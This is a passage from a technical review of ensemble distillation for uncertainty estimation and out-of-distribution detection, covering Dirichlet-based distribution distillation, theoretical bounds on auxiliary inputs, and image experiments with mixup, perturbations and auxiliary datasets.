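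### Distribution distillation

Malinin and colleagues proposed distribution distillation, which trains a single student to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average.

For a given input, each member predicts a set of probabilities π over the classes. The student describes the whole collection with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities:

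$$p(\pi\mid x)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_c=e^{z_c},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$$

The $z_c$ are the student's logits, and the gamma functions Γ make the total probability equal one. The mean prediction for class *c* is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, which is the ordinary softmax. The sum $\alpha_0$ determines how tightly the predictions cluster around that mean. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change an ordinary classifier's predictions, but in the Dirichlet student it changes the spread while leaving the mean the same. The student therefore needs no extra outputs to represent the spread.

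With two classes, setting α to (50, 50), (1, 1) or (0.1, 0.1) gives a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Knowledge uncertainty is 0.005, 0.19 and 0.56 nats, respectively. An ordinary student would predict (0.5, 0.5) in all three cases.

Training minimises the average of $-\ln p(\pi_m\mid x)$ over the members *m* and the inputs of the transfer set. A probability that rounds to zero makes the loss infinite, so Malinin and colleagues mixed each member's prediction with a tiny share of the uniform distribution. On image data they also started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1. Without the higher starting temperature, the members' confident predictions lie at the extremes while an untrained student's Dirichlet lies near the middle, and the two overlap too little for training to work well.

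The Dirichlet is a restrictive shape. At *x* = 3 in the one-dimensional example, one ensemble member gives 0.5 and the other 0.999994, and no two-class Dirichlet has separate peaks at those values. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible distribution may be necessary. Park, Lee and Shin (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, replace the Dirichlet with a Gaussian process, treat each ensemble member as a random draw from it, and report better results than earlier methods. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead trains students to predict chosen averages over the teacher's networks, such as data uncertainty, so it doesn't need to assume any shape for the spread.

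The ensemble probably matters more than the form of the output. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, evidential models, which learn a distribution over predictions from the labels alone, were among the worst at detecting far-OOD inputs, while ensembles were among the best.

### The three spirals

Distribution distillation changes what the student learns about each input but still uses the same training inputs. Malinin and colleagues tested the effect of this on three classes of points in the plane. Each class forms a spiral arm that gets noisier and further from the other arms as it winds outwards. They trained 100 networks on 1,000 points per class, then distilled the networks into one student.

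Near the arms, the student reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty well. Its data uncertainty was high where the classes overlapped, and it correctly separated this from knowledge uncertainty. Far from the arms, the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty was high, but the student's was low in some regions, as if the ensemble members agreed there.

To repair the holes, Malinin and colleagues sampled points from a thick ring far outside the spirals, had the ensemble label them, and added them to the transfer set. The new student's map resembled the ensemble's much more closely. The cost in accuracy was negligible:

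| Transfer set | Error of ordinary student (%) | Error of distribution-distilled student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 12.39 | 12.47 |
| Training points and ring | 12.41 | 12.50 |

The ensemble's error was 12.37%, and the average single network's was 13.21%. With 1,000 test points per class, the change from 12.47% to 12.50% is about one point in 3,000.

Malinin and colleagues conclude that learning an ensemble's behaviour on OOD inputs from familiar inputs alone "is challenging and may require the use of additional training data". The experiment supports this, though they present uncertainty only in maps, without measurements. They also show no map for the ordinary student, so we can't tell whether the ring would have corrected its total uncertainty too.

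The maps don't show what happens far beyond the ring either. If the student is a ReLU network, the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that total uncertainty falls back towards zero far out in almost any direction, because the mean of the Dirichlet is an ordinary softmax. Knowledge uncertainty is part of the total, so it must fall too.

### A bound on what added inputs can promise

In the one-dimensional example, the added input at *x* = 3 was too far from *x* = 10 to be of use there. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned this intuition into a theorem about outlier exposure, in which there is no teacher and every auxiliary input has equal probabilities as its target. They measure the gap between the auxiliary inputs and the real OOD inputs with the Wasserstein distance *W*. This is the smallest average distance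 over which one would have to move the auxiliary inputs to make their distribution the same as that of the real ones. With high probability,

$$R_D(\hat w)\le\min_w\big[R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w)\big]+\alpha L\,W(D_O,D_A)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

The left side is the trained classifier's expected loss on familiar inputs plus α times its expected loss on real OOD inputs. On the right, $R_I$ and $R_A$ are the expected losses on familiar and auxiliary inputs, $D_O$ and $D_A$ are the distributions of real and auxiliary OOD inputs, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of familiar and auxiliary training examples. More examples shrink only the last two terms, so collecting more auxiliary inputs of the same kind does not reduce the distance term.

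The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws, the losses are bounded, and the weights $\hat w$ minimise the training loss. It also assumes that the loss on an OOD input changes by no more than *L* for each unit of distance between inputs, with a similar limit for changes in the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that bounded inputs and weights make these conditions realistic for deep networks. This boundedness keeps *L* finite but does not ensure that it is small, and a large *L* makes the guarantee weak.

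The distance term is an upper limit on the rise in OOD loss, which a particular classifier may not reach. Suppose all the auxiliary inputs are at *x* = 3 and all the real OOD inputs are at *x* = 10, a distance of 7. For a logit that changes by up to 4 per unit, *L* is 2, so the limit is 14 nats when α is 1. The student with *c* = 0 reaches this limit, as its loss against equal probabilities rises from 5.3 to 19.3 nats. The loss of the student with *c* = 5.45 rises only from 0.1 to 3.8 nats.

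A similar inequality holds when a teacher supplies the labels. The student's average KL divergence from its teacher on real OOD inputs can exceed the average on the added inputs by at most *L* times the distance, where *L* now limits how fast this divergence changes. This follows from the definition of the distance, and it limits only how far the student departs from the teacher, which may itself be wrong.

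Wang and colleagues address this by training on the worst distribution within a radius ρ of the auxiliary one. This reduces the distance in the bound by ρ but increases the first term, because one classifier has to do well on all the distributions within that radius. If the radius were large enough, they would include the familiar distribution.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derive a related bound differently. They consider how badly a detector could do on real OOD inputs even if it is ideal on the training distribution, including its auxiliary outliers. The students that matched the ensemble up to *x* = 1 illustrate the problem, since they did equally well in training but differed greatly at *x* = 3. Adding more outliers of the same kind does not remove this error, but adding new kinds can, because they rule out some of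 the bad detectors.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of diverse outliers with three clusters of in-distribution points in the plane. A network trained with outliers from 10 clusters detected only some of the surrounding OOD region, while one trained with outliers from 1,000 clusters detected more of it. Their theorem shows only that diversity lowers the upper bound on the error, which doesn't guarantee a lower error.

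### The ceiling set by the teacher

Even a perfect copy of an ensemble has the ensemble's faults. At *x* = −3, both members of the one-dimensional ensemble have a logit of −12, so the ensemble is practically certain of the second class, although no training input lies below −1. Adding *x* = −3 to the transfer set would only reinforce the student's certainty. The same would happen with the letter "I", the letter on which the members agreed most in the digit experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

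If the student's predictions equal the teacher's on every test input, any score computed from them ranks the inputs in the same order and gives the same AUROC. An ordinary student that matches the ensemble's average prediction therefore can't beat it at OOD detection. A student trained by distribution distillation has a different limit because it can also use knowledge uncertainty, but that signal is only as good as the disagreement among the ensemble members. If Li and colleagues are right that this disagreement fades with more training data, the limit falls too.

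*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested classifiers on a practical task, identifying online services from encrypted network traffic. The ensemble members disagreed little, and their average AUROC was within 1.5 points of the ensemble's. The student from distribution distillation was the worst detector of unknown services in the comparison when scored by its logits. The paper attributes this partly to how little disagreement there was to distil, and cautions that results on a single dataset with 100 classes do not refute the method.

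The ceiling applies only to faithful students. Stanton and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, where a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students learned a Dirichlet distribution from an ensemble of language-model predictions on Amazon reviews, and they expressed uncertainty better than the ensemble on some unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper attributes this to either early stopping or the Dirichlet's tendency towards spread-out predictions. Such gains are hard to rely on because the distillation loss does not optimize for them.

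### From the plane to images

Toy problems show that a student can lose its teacher's uncertainty on unseen inputs and that added inputs can restore it, but not how often either happens with images. In two dimensions, a few thousand points can densely fill a ring that every path outwards from the data must cross. No transfer set could fill a comparable shell around photographs with 3,072 dimensions. Hein and colleagues encountered this problem when image classifiers they had trained to be uncertain on random noise were still highly confident on some images very close to the noise.

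Image data are easier in one respect, because pixel values are bounded and a student doesn't need to stay uncertain over an infinite distance. The added inputs also don't have to cover every possible array of pixels, only the kinds of image that are likely to occur. Whether a convenient dataset comes close enough to those has to be tested. In Malinin and colleagues' image experiments, for instance, added images brought the distribution-distilled student close to its ensemble but did not consistently help the ordinary student.

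Distance is also a poorer guide for images than for points in the plane. Mirroring a photograph can change nearly every pixel without changing what it shows. A bound based on pixel distances may therefore be of little use in predicting which auxiliary images will help. Wang and colleagues' own training algorithm alters the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

The ring in the spiral experiment lies far from every class, so it models far-OOD inputs. CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 network are more like points in the gaps between the spiral arms, close to training inputs on several sides. Malinin and colleagues added no points in those gaps.

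## Experiments with altered or generated versions of the training images

The training set is the easiest source of extra inputs for an image classifier. Researchers have rotated and recoloured training images, blended pairs of them, shifted their pixels in chosen directions, and used generators to produce new ones. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, fidelity or calibration on familiar images. Work led by Giung Nam also examined uncertainty on unfamiliar images, but used entropy histograms instead of AUROC.

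### More varied inputs and fidelity

Stanton and colleagues tested whether more varied inputs make a student copy its teacher more faithfully. Their teacher was an ensemble of five 56-layer ResNets, trained on CIFAR-100 with random crops and flips. The student was a single network of the same design, trained for 300 epochs on the ensemble's predictions without true labels.

On top of the crops and flips, they tried rotations of up to 20 degrees, vertical flips, colour changes and combinations of these. They also tried mixup, which makes a new image as a weighted average of two training images:

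$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$$

Some students received blends of two training images, mixed in a proportion λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup averages the two labels in the same proportion, but here the ensemble labelled each blend. Other students received images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The remaining two sources were random noise and SVHN digits.

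Mixup at a temperature of 4 gave the highest fidelity. The student and teacher chose the same class on 86% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 84.5% for crops and flips at the same temperature. They still disagreed on 1,400 images, all of familiar kinds. Many of the alterations improved fidelity slightly over crops and flips at a temperature of 1, but raising the temperature to 4 with crops and flips alone helped about as much, without adding any inputs. With VGG-16, a different type of network, agreement never exceeded 85%.

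Agreement also overstates how much a student has learned from its particular teacher. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right on 80% of images must agree on at least 60% of them. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a separate ensemble and found that they often agreed with the original ensemble nearly as much as its own students did.

The student did worse on every measure with noise and SVHN images than with crops and flips. All the measures used CIFAR-100 test images, so the experiment shows that OOD inputs can harm predictions on familiar images. It doesn't show whether the student became more cautious on unfamiliar images, including SVHN, which would be the reason for adding OOD inputs.

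### The trade-off between identifying a student and training it

Fidelity can be low because the transfer set doesn't identify the right student, or because training fails to find that student. To tell these apart, Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the altered training images themselves. With crops and flips, the student matched its teacher almost perfectly. With rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, agreement fell to between 80% and 90%. With all three combined, it fell to 60% in self-distillation, where the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. That student had enough capacity to match its teacher exactly, since it could have had the same weights.

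Even so, the combined alterations led to better agreement on test images than some milder alterations that the student had fitted more closely. Stanton and colleagues conclude that inputs from outside the teacher's training data make it easier to identify the right student but harder to train it.

They tried to fix this in a simpler experiment, in which a 20-layer network learned to copy another. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered agreement. They then started the student's weights between random values and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights still disagreed substantially with its teacher after training, but one that started 37.5% of the way there reached nearly 100% agreement. This shows that the student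 can match its teacher closely, but ordinary training from a random start does not find the weights that do so.

This weakens the case made by the toy examples, where a student could fit every added input. A deep network can be trained on the ensemble's prediction for an unfamiliar kind of image and still fail to learn it, or learn it but make worse predictions on other inputs. A bigger student may not fix this, since increasing the depth from 56 to 110 layers improved accuracy but not fidelity.

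### Shared views and long training

Beyer and colleagues got much better results from strong alterations by training for far longer than usual. Their teacher was a single large ResNet, not an ensemble, and their student was a ResNet-50 that needs about a tenth of the teacher's computation. They compared using stored teacher predictions, giving the teacher and student separate random crops, giving both the same crop, and giving both the same mixup blend.

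On a dataset with only 1,020 training photographs of flowers, students trained for 10,000 epochs on stored teacher predictions, or on different crops from the teacher's, levelled off at a lower accuracy than students that saw the same crops as the teacher. Giving the teacher and student the same blended images raised accuracy further, while sharing crops alone had already raised it significantly. The students with stored predictions had a much lower training loss, which Beyer and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the small dataset. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of a good student when the transfer set is too easy to fit.

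They argue that heavy distortion is safe when the teacher and student see the same view of an image, because a student that matches the teacher on a distorted image is still becoming more like the teacher. This gives some support to Englesson and Azizpour's unquantified remark that aggressive transformations helped.

On ImageNet, blends did slightly worse than shared crops in short runs, probably because the student had not yet fitted them, but did better in longer runs. Training for 1,200 epochs with blends matched 4,800 with shared crops. The longest run reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the teacher. On the smaller datasets, the student eventually equalled its teacher and did not overfit even after a million epochs.

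However, Beyer and colleagues measured only accuracy, which is not evidence of fidelity because two equally accurate classifiers can be wrong about different images. After 5,000 epochs, the 20-layer student in Stanton and colleagues' experiment still disagreed with its teacher on one training image in six. Neither experiment shows whether much longer training on strong alterations would also transfer the teacher's uncertainty.

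### Fidelity and calibration

Fidelity to the teacher can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Among the students that Stanton and colleagues distilled from ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. This is plausibly because ensembles tend to be well calibrated on familiar images, so a student that copies them more closely is better calibrated too.

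They also split CIFAR-100 into halves and trained ensembles on one half. A student distilled on the other, unseen half was more faithful to the ensemble and better calibrated than one distilled on the ensemble's training half, but less accurate. Distilling on both halves combined the advantages. These results fit the observation by Malinin and colleagues that ensemble members disagree more on held-out data, since new images of the same kind then carry more information about the ensemble's uncertainty. The gain was modest, and the best agreement between student and ensemble was around 85%.

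A student trained with mixup at a temperature of 1 had a lower negative log-likelihood than its teacher ensemble at every ensemble size compared. A perfect copy would only have matched the ensemble, so fidelity to the teacher does not account for every improvement in the predicted probabilities.

### Blended images and a teacher that never trained on them

A mixup image, which blends two photographs, is unlike anything in a normal training set, so the teacher's prediction for it may be a poor target. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*. They fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained image classifiers on the target task, then distilled each into a small network called MobileNet. Each teacher was a single network, and only the students were trained with mixup.

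On CIFAR-100, with a temperature of 2 and no true labels, the students did as follows with and without mixup:

| Teacher | Accuracy (%), plain / mixup | Average confidence (%), plain / mixup | ECE, plain / mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.8 / 86.3 | 86.4 / 87.5 | 0.040 / 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8 / 85.8 | 87.4 / 88.8 | 0.048 / 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.0 / 84.1 | 88.0 / 88.9 | 0.061 / 0.050 |
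| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.6 / 81.1 | 76.6 / 77.5 | 0.031 / 0.036 |

With the strongest teacher, ConvNeXt-Large, mixup halved the student's calibration error. Medina and colleagues credit mixup with reducing overconfidence, but it made all four students slightly more confident on average. Three of them became better calibrated, apparently because their accuracy rose by more than their confidence, which narrowed the gap between the two. The fourth, taught by ConvNeXt-Tiny, was already underconfident, and its calibration got worse, so the paper's general claim that mixup lowers calibration error is wrong for this teacher.

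Medina and colleagues also measured how the teachers respond to blends. They compare the teacher's prediction for a blend with the same blend of its two separate predictions:

$$L_{NL}(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\lambda p_T(x_i)+(1-\lambda)p_T(x_j)\,\big\|\,p_T(\tilde x)\big)$$

This measure is zero for a teacher whose predictions change linearly from one image to the other. For ConvNeXt-Large, it averaged 2.02 nats and peaked at 3.65 nats near equal mixing. Dividing it by the entropy of the teacher's prediction for the blend gave a ratio above one for the stronger teachers around equal mixing. The researchers interpret this as a signal that is mostly confusion and only partly useful information about the classes.

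"Confusion" is a slightly misleading word for this. Suppose a teacher of 100 classes is certain about a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a truck, and then receives an equal blend of the two:

| Prediction for the blend | $L_{NL}$ (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.5, truck 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cat 0.9, truck 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Frog 0.92, cat 0.04, truck 0.04 | 2.53 | 0.33 | 7.6 |
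| Equal probability for all 100 classes | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.85 |

The ratio is below one when a teacher spreads its probability evenly and above one when it confidently picks one class, so a high ratio is a sign of misplaced confidence. This matters for OOD detection because a student that copies such targets learns to be confident about strange images. An ensemble would probably be a better teacher here, since its members can be confident about different classes, which makes their average uncertain, but Medina and colleagues did not test one.

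The students did not copy these targets closely. With ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher, the KL divergence from teacher to student was 0.039 nats on real images and 0.320 on blends. The students' predictions also changed more smoothly between images than their teachers' did, at every value of λ. Medina and colleagues see this as a useful property that the students acquired independently of their teachers. It may instead be that a small network could not fit the teacher's abrupt changes, which would be another case of the training difficulty that Stanton and colleagues describe. I favour this simpler explanation because the loss on CIFAR-100 rewarded only matching the teacher.

 

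On ImageNet, the three stronger teachers produced students with calibration errors between 0.038 and 0.046. The weak teacher, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had an error of 0.152, and its student had an error of 0.194, worse than the 0.127 reported for a MobileNet trained without distillation. The 0.127 cannot be right given that MobileNet's average confidence of 86.0% and accuracy of 70.1%, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between the two, which is 0.159. The weak teacher's student may still be worse than the MobileNet, but by a smaller margin. No ImageNet student was distilled without mixup, so the weak teacher alone could account for its student's high error.

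The paper's robustness tests measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Under the heaviest fog, the student distilled from ConvNeXt-Large classified 64.9% of images correctly, compared with 46.9% for the baseline. Under the heaviest pixelation, the student was slightly less accurate than the baseline, at 18.1% compared with 19.5%. These images still belong to known classes, so the results measure recognition under distortion, not OOD detection.

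### Generated images that expose the student's mistakes

When training images are altered at random, much of the training uses images that the student already handles well. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) instead search for images on which the teacher and student differ. Covariate shift means that the kinds of input change between training and use while the correct labels stay the same.

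In one test, the training set for a celebrity gender classifier contained only young, blond women and older men who were not blond. Hair colour matches gender in every one of these images, so a student can do well by using hair colour, which is an example of the identifiability problem. Popp and colleagues distilled a student on these images and found that it disagreed with its teacher on 2,351 test images, 96% of which belonged to groups missing from the training set.

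Their method, ConfiG, starts from a training image and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit it towards a chosen class *y*. It adjusts the generator's inputs to minimise

$$p_S(y\mid x)^2+\big(1-p_T(y\mid x)\big)^2$$

The first term is small when the student assigns the class a low probability, and the second term is small when the teacher assigns it a high one. A typical generated image shows a young man with blond hair, which the teacher classifies correctly and the student misclassifies. A new student then trains on a mixture of real and generated images, with the teacher's predictions as targets.

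On the celebrity images, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 53.4% to 88.2%, close to the teacher's 91.9%. The best competing generator reached 75.7%. On images of waterbirds and landbirds with misleading backgrounds, lowest-group accuracy rose from 13.0% to 39.5%, still far below the teacher's 93.8%. Stronger crops, flips and mixup, which take less compute, reached 37.2% on the real bird images alone, and adding the generated images raised this to 51.6%.

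Popp and colleagues did not measure calibration or OOD detection, and their criterion is poorly suited to improving OOD detection. It selects images on which the teacher is confident, so the student learns to classify more kinds of familiar object correctly. Correcting a student's overconfidence on OOD inputs requires images on which the student is confident but the teacher is unsure.

### Perturbations that make ensemble members disagree

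Because ensemble members largely agree on their training images, *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021), the earlier of two papers led by Nam, proposes shifting each image slightly in a direction that changes the ensemble's predictions. The procedure picks one member *m*, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, and moves the image along the gradient of the weighted sum of that member's probabilities:

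$$\tilde x=x+\gamma\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_x\,\big(w^{\top}p_m(x)\big)$$

For example, if the weights are 0.8 for airplane and −0.6 for bird, the shift tends to move probability from bird to airplane. The ensemble then labels the shifted image. A variant called ConfODS takes larger steps where the teacher is more confident.

The method relies on the members' gradients being similar enough that a shift computed from one member affects them all, but by different amounts. If the gradients were identical, the members' predictions would move together and no disagreement would appear.

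*Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later tested ConfODS on the type of student used in the earlier paper, with an ensemble of four as the teacher. ConfODS reduced the calibration error on familiar test images from 0.043 to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.130 to 0.123 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain disappeared after temperature scaling, when the error was 0.043 without ConfODS and 0.046 with it.

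Nam and colleagues also revised the method. Their student contains several subnetworks that share most of their weights, and each subnetwork copies one ensemble member. The new perturbation moves an image towards greater disagreement among the ensemble members and less disagreement among the subnetworks:

$$g=\nabla_x\Big(\mathrm{Div}_T(x)-\mathrm{Div}_S(x)\Big)$$

Here Div is the average KL divergence between pairs of members or subnetworks. The shifted image is one on which the ensemble's members disagree much more than the student's subnetworks do. The shift is too small to notice, with the same overall size as random noise of standard deviation 1/255. After training, averaging the subnetworks' weights gives a single network that needs one forward pass.

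On CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of four, Nam and colleagues obtained these results on familiar test images:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Negative log-likelihood after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no distillation | 77.9 | 0.060 | 0.882 |
| Plain distillation | 79.1 | 0.130 | 0.861 |
| Averaged student, no perturbation | 79.5 | 0.124 | 0.837 |
| Averaged student, ConfODS | 79.3 | 0.115 | 0.840 |
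| Averaged student, new perturbation | 80.0 | 0.067 | 0.772 |
| Ensemble | 81.4 | 0.031 | 0.700 |

ConfODS lowered the averaged student's calibration error only slightly. The new perturbation nearly halved the calibration error, but plain distillation had more than doubled it, so the improved student was only about as well calibrated as an ordinary network. After temperature scaling, the error was 0.041 with the new perturbation and 0.046 without it. The improvement in negative log-likelihood (last column) is more substantial, because it remains after temperature scaling and closes about half of the gap to the ensemble.

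The revised method also did better on corrupted images. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, ConfODS lowered the averaged student's accuracy from 50.0% to 47.2%, while the new perturbation raised it to 51.4%. The new perturbation also cut the calibration error from 0.321 to 0.208, compared with 0.114 for the ensemble. On ImageNet the benefit was very small. With an ensemble of two, accuracy rose from 77.30% to 77.38% and calibration error fell from 0.029 to 0.027.

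Nam and colleagues used unfamiliar images from SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (mostly scene photographs). They plotted entropy histograms for familiar and unfamiliar images together, which helps distinguish a student that detects unfamiliar images from one that is uncertain about all images. Their students were more uncertain on the unfamiliar images than earlier distilled students and behaved more like the ensemble. This is better evidence than Englesson and Azizpour's histograms, and it covers more than one dataset, but Nam and colleagues reported no AUROC, so the size of any gain in detection is unknown.

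It is also unclear how much of the ensemble's disagreement such a student can reproduce. The shared-weight design, BatchEnsemble, was the student in the earlier paper and the starting point for the later one. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared it with an ordinary ensemble on a small digit classifier with four members. The ordinary ensemble's members disagreed substantially, while BatchEnsemble's hardly disagreed, even on OOD inputs. Distillation may increase the disagreement, since each subnetwork copies a different member. The averaged student loses the disagreement in any case, because it makes only one prediction for each image.

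## Experiments with images from other datasets, labelled by the teacher

Altered training images still mostly show the known classes. To expose a student to other kinds of objects, researchers have added images from a second dataset, called auxiliary images, and had the ensemble label them. Malinin and colleagues tested this idea most directly and measured OOD detection by AUROC, a measurement that the experiments with altered images did not include.

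### Three tasks with 100-network ensembles

After the spirals, Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 VGG-16 networks, an older and simpler design than the ResNet, on each of three photograph datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They distilled each ensemble into an ordinary student, which copies the ensemble's average prediction, and a distribution-distilled student, which also copies the spread of its predictions. Some students trained on the original images alone, while others also trained on auxiliary images, from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 task and from CIFAR-10 for the other two. The auxiliary images doubled the transfer set for the CIFAR tasks and enlarged it by half for Tiny ImageNet.

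Training treated the two kinds of image identically so, unlike outlier exposure, it did not require deciding in advance which images were OOD. If an auxiliary image showed a known class, the ensemble could label it confidently.

The table gives AUROC in percent, using total uncertainty as the score. It shows student results without and with auxiliary images, each averaged over three runs.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary student, without / with | Distribution-distilled student, without / with |
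|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 / 88.6 | 91.5 / 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9 | 91.8 | 86.9 / 86.5 | 88.6 / 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.6 | 82.4 | 73.8 / 80.6 | 80.6 / 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 70.5 | 76.6 | 68.5 / 74.2 | 74.4 / 77.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 67.5 | 69.7 | 68.7 / 68.8 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 73.1 / 73.1 | 74.8 / 74.1 |

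On CIFAR-10, auxiliary images brought the distribution-distilled student to within half a point of the ensemble. They did not help the ordinary student, which remained a worse detector than a single network trained on labels. On CIFAR-100, both students improved, and the ordinary student gained more, rising by about six or seven points. Neither student improved on Tiny ImageNet.

Malinin and colleagues write that the ordinary student performed comparably to the ensemble on CIFAR-100. That is roughly true with auxiliary images, but without them the student was worse than a single network on this dataset too.

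On CIFAR-100, the distribution-distilled student slightly outscored its ensemble when both were scored by total uncertainty, but not when they were scored by knowledge uncertainty. Switching to knowledge uncertainty raised the student's score against LSUN from 83.8% to 86.5%, but the ensemble reached 88.4%.

The extra images barely affected accuracy. The ordinary student's error stayed at 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 28.0% to 28.2% on CIFAR-100. A team repeating the experiment may not need as many networks. In further tests of the distribution-distilled student with auxiliary images, 20 ensemble members did better than five, but using more than 20 brought no clear benefit.

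### Why the benefit varied

The difference is partly because the ordinary student had less room to improve on Tiny ImageNet. Without auxiliary images, it was already within about two points of the ensemble, compared with more than eight points behind on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images show only ten kinds of object, so they may also reveal little about how a 200-class ensemble treats everything else.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain. The ordinary student was about five points behind its ensemble, and adding the images did not narrow the gap. The same images helped the distribution-distilled student, so the ensemble's predictions for them must have contained useful information. Malinin and colleagues conclude that information about the ensemble's diversity is important for good OOD detection.

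That explanation can't be complete, because the table scores both students by total uncertainty, which depends only on the mean prediction. An ordinary student could have matched that prediction, so the difference must come from training.

Malinin and colleagues found one such difference when they compared the distribution-distilled student with the ensemble. The student was more uncertain on OOD images, and auxiliary images raised its total uncertainty further. They attribute this to a loss that heavily penalises a Dirichlet for giving almost no probability to any ensemble member's prediction. When the members disagree in a pattern the Dirichlet cannot match, the student spreads its distribution too widely. This doesn't lower AUROC as long as familiar images still rank below OOD images in uncertainty. The student's high AUROC is therefore only partly a result of copying the ensemble accurately,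 which also explains how it could score higher than the ensemble.

The temperature also differed, with the distribution-distilled students starting at 10 and finishing at 1, while the ordinary students trained at 2.5 throughout, a value that Malinin and colleagues chose for classification accuracy. At a temperature of 2.5, it matters whether one softens the members' predictions before or after averaging them. Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two classes, with logits of 5 and 0 for the first class relative to the second. At a temperature of 1, the ensemble's average probability for the first class is 0.75, with an entropy of 0.57 nats. If one softens each member's prediction at 2.5 before averaging, a student that matches the result perfectly gives 0.88 when returned to a temperature of 1, with an entropy of 0.36 nats. The student is more confident than the ensemble because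 the members disagree, and training on more images with the same kind of target would not fix this. Malinin and colleagues describe softening each member first for distribution distillation but do not specify the order for ordinary students. The large gain on CIFAR-100 still occurred at the same temperature.

The entropy histograms agree with the AUROCs. In all three tasks, the ordinary students matched the ensemble's uncertainty on familiar images but were too confident on OOD images. The only exception was the CIFAR-100 student trained with auxiliary images, which matched the ensemble on both.

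On familiar images, that student's calibration error also fell from 0.082 to 0.019 and its negative log-likelihood from 1.06 to 0.98, whereas auxiliary images barely changed the calibration of the other ordinary students. The CIFAR-10 photographs may have helped partly because they were new but similar to the training images. Stanton and colleagues had seen calibration improve when they distilled on CIFAR-100 images that the ensemble had not trained on. Testing this explanation would require knowing how much the ensembles disagreed on each auxiliary set, which Malinin and colleagues do not report.

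The teacher's training matters as well as the images it labels. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) distilled a teacher trained with outlier exposure, using only familiar images. The student scored 94.5% at OOD detection on SVHN, and the teacher scored 94.2%. A student can therefore sometimes acquire good OOD detection without seeing any unfamiliar inputs during distillation. The teacher was a single network, which may be easier to copy than an average of 100 networks.

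### The apparent conflict with earlier work

Malinin and colleagues say their poor result for the ordinary CIFAR-10 student contrasts with the findings of Englesson and Azizpour and of Li and Hoiem. The findings may not conflict, because neither earlier paper reported AUROC for its students, and Englesson and Azizpour used no auxiliary images.

The labelling also differed. Malinin and colleagues ran the ensemble once on each original image, then trained the students on versions they had flipped, shifted by up to four pixels and rotated by up to 15 degrees. Englesson and Azizpour replaced this practice. Neither group combined auxiliary images with a new label for every altered version, so the ordinary CIFAR-10 student might have done better with consistent labels.

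*Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) states that distribution distillation needs fine-tuning on auxiliary data to fully capture the ensemble's uncertainty. The CIFAR results fit this claim, but the Tiny ImageNet results do not fit it well. On Tiny ImageNet, the student without auxiliary images was already within half a point of the ensemble on total uncertainty, and adding these images slightly lowered its AUROC.

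### G-distillation and unfamiliar examples of known classes

Li and Hoiem tested auxiliary images on unfamiliar examples of known classes. They built four tasks:

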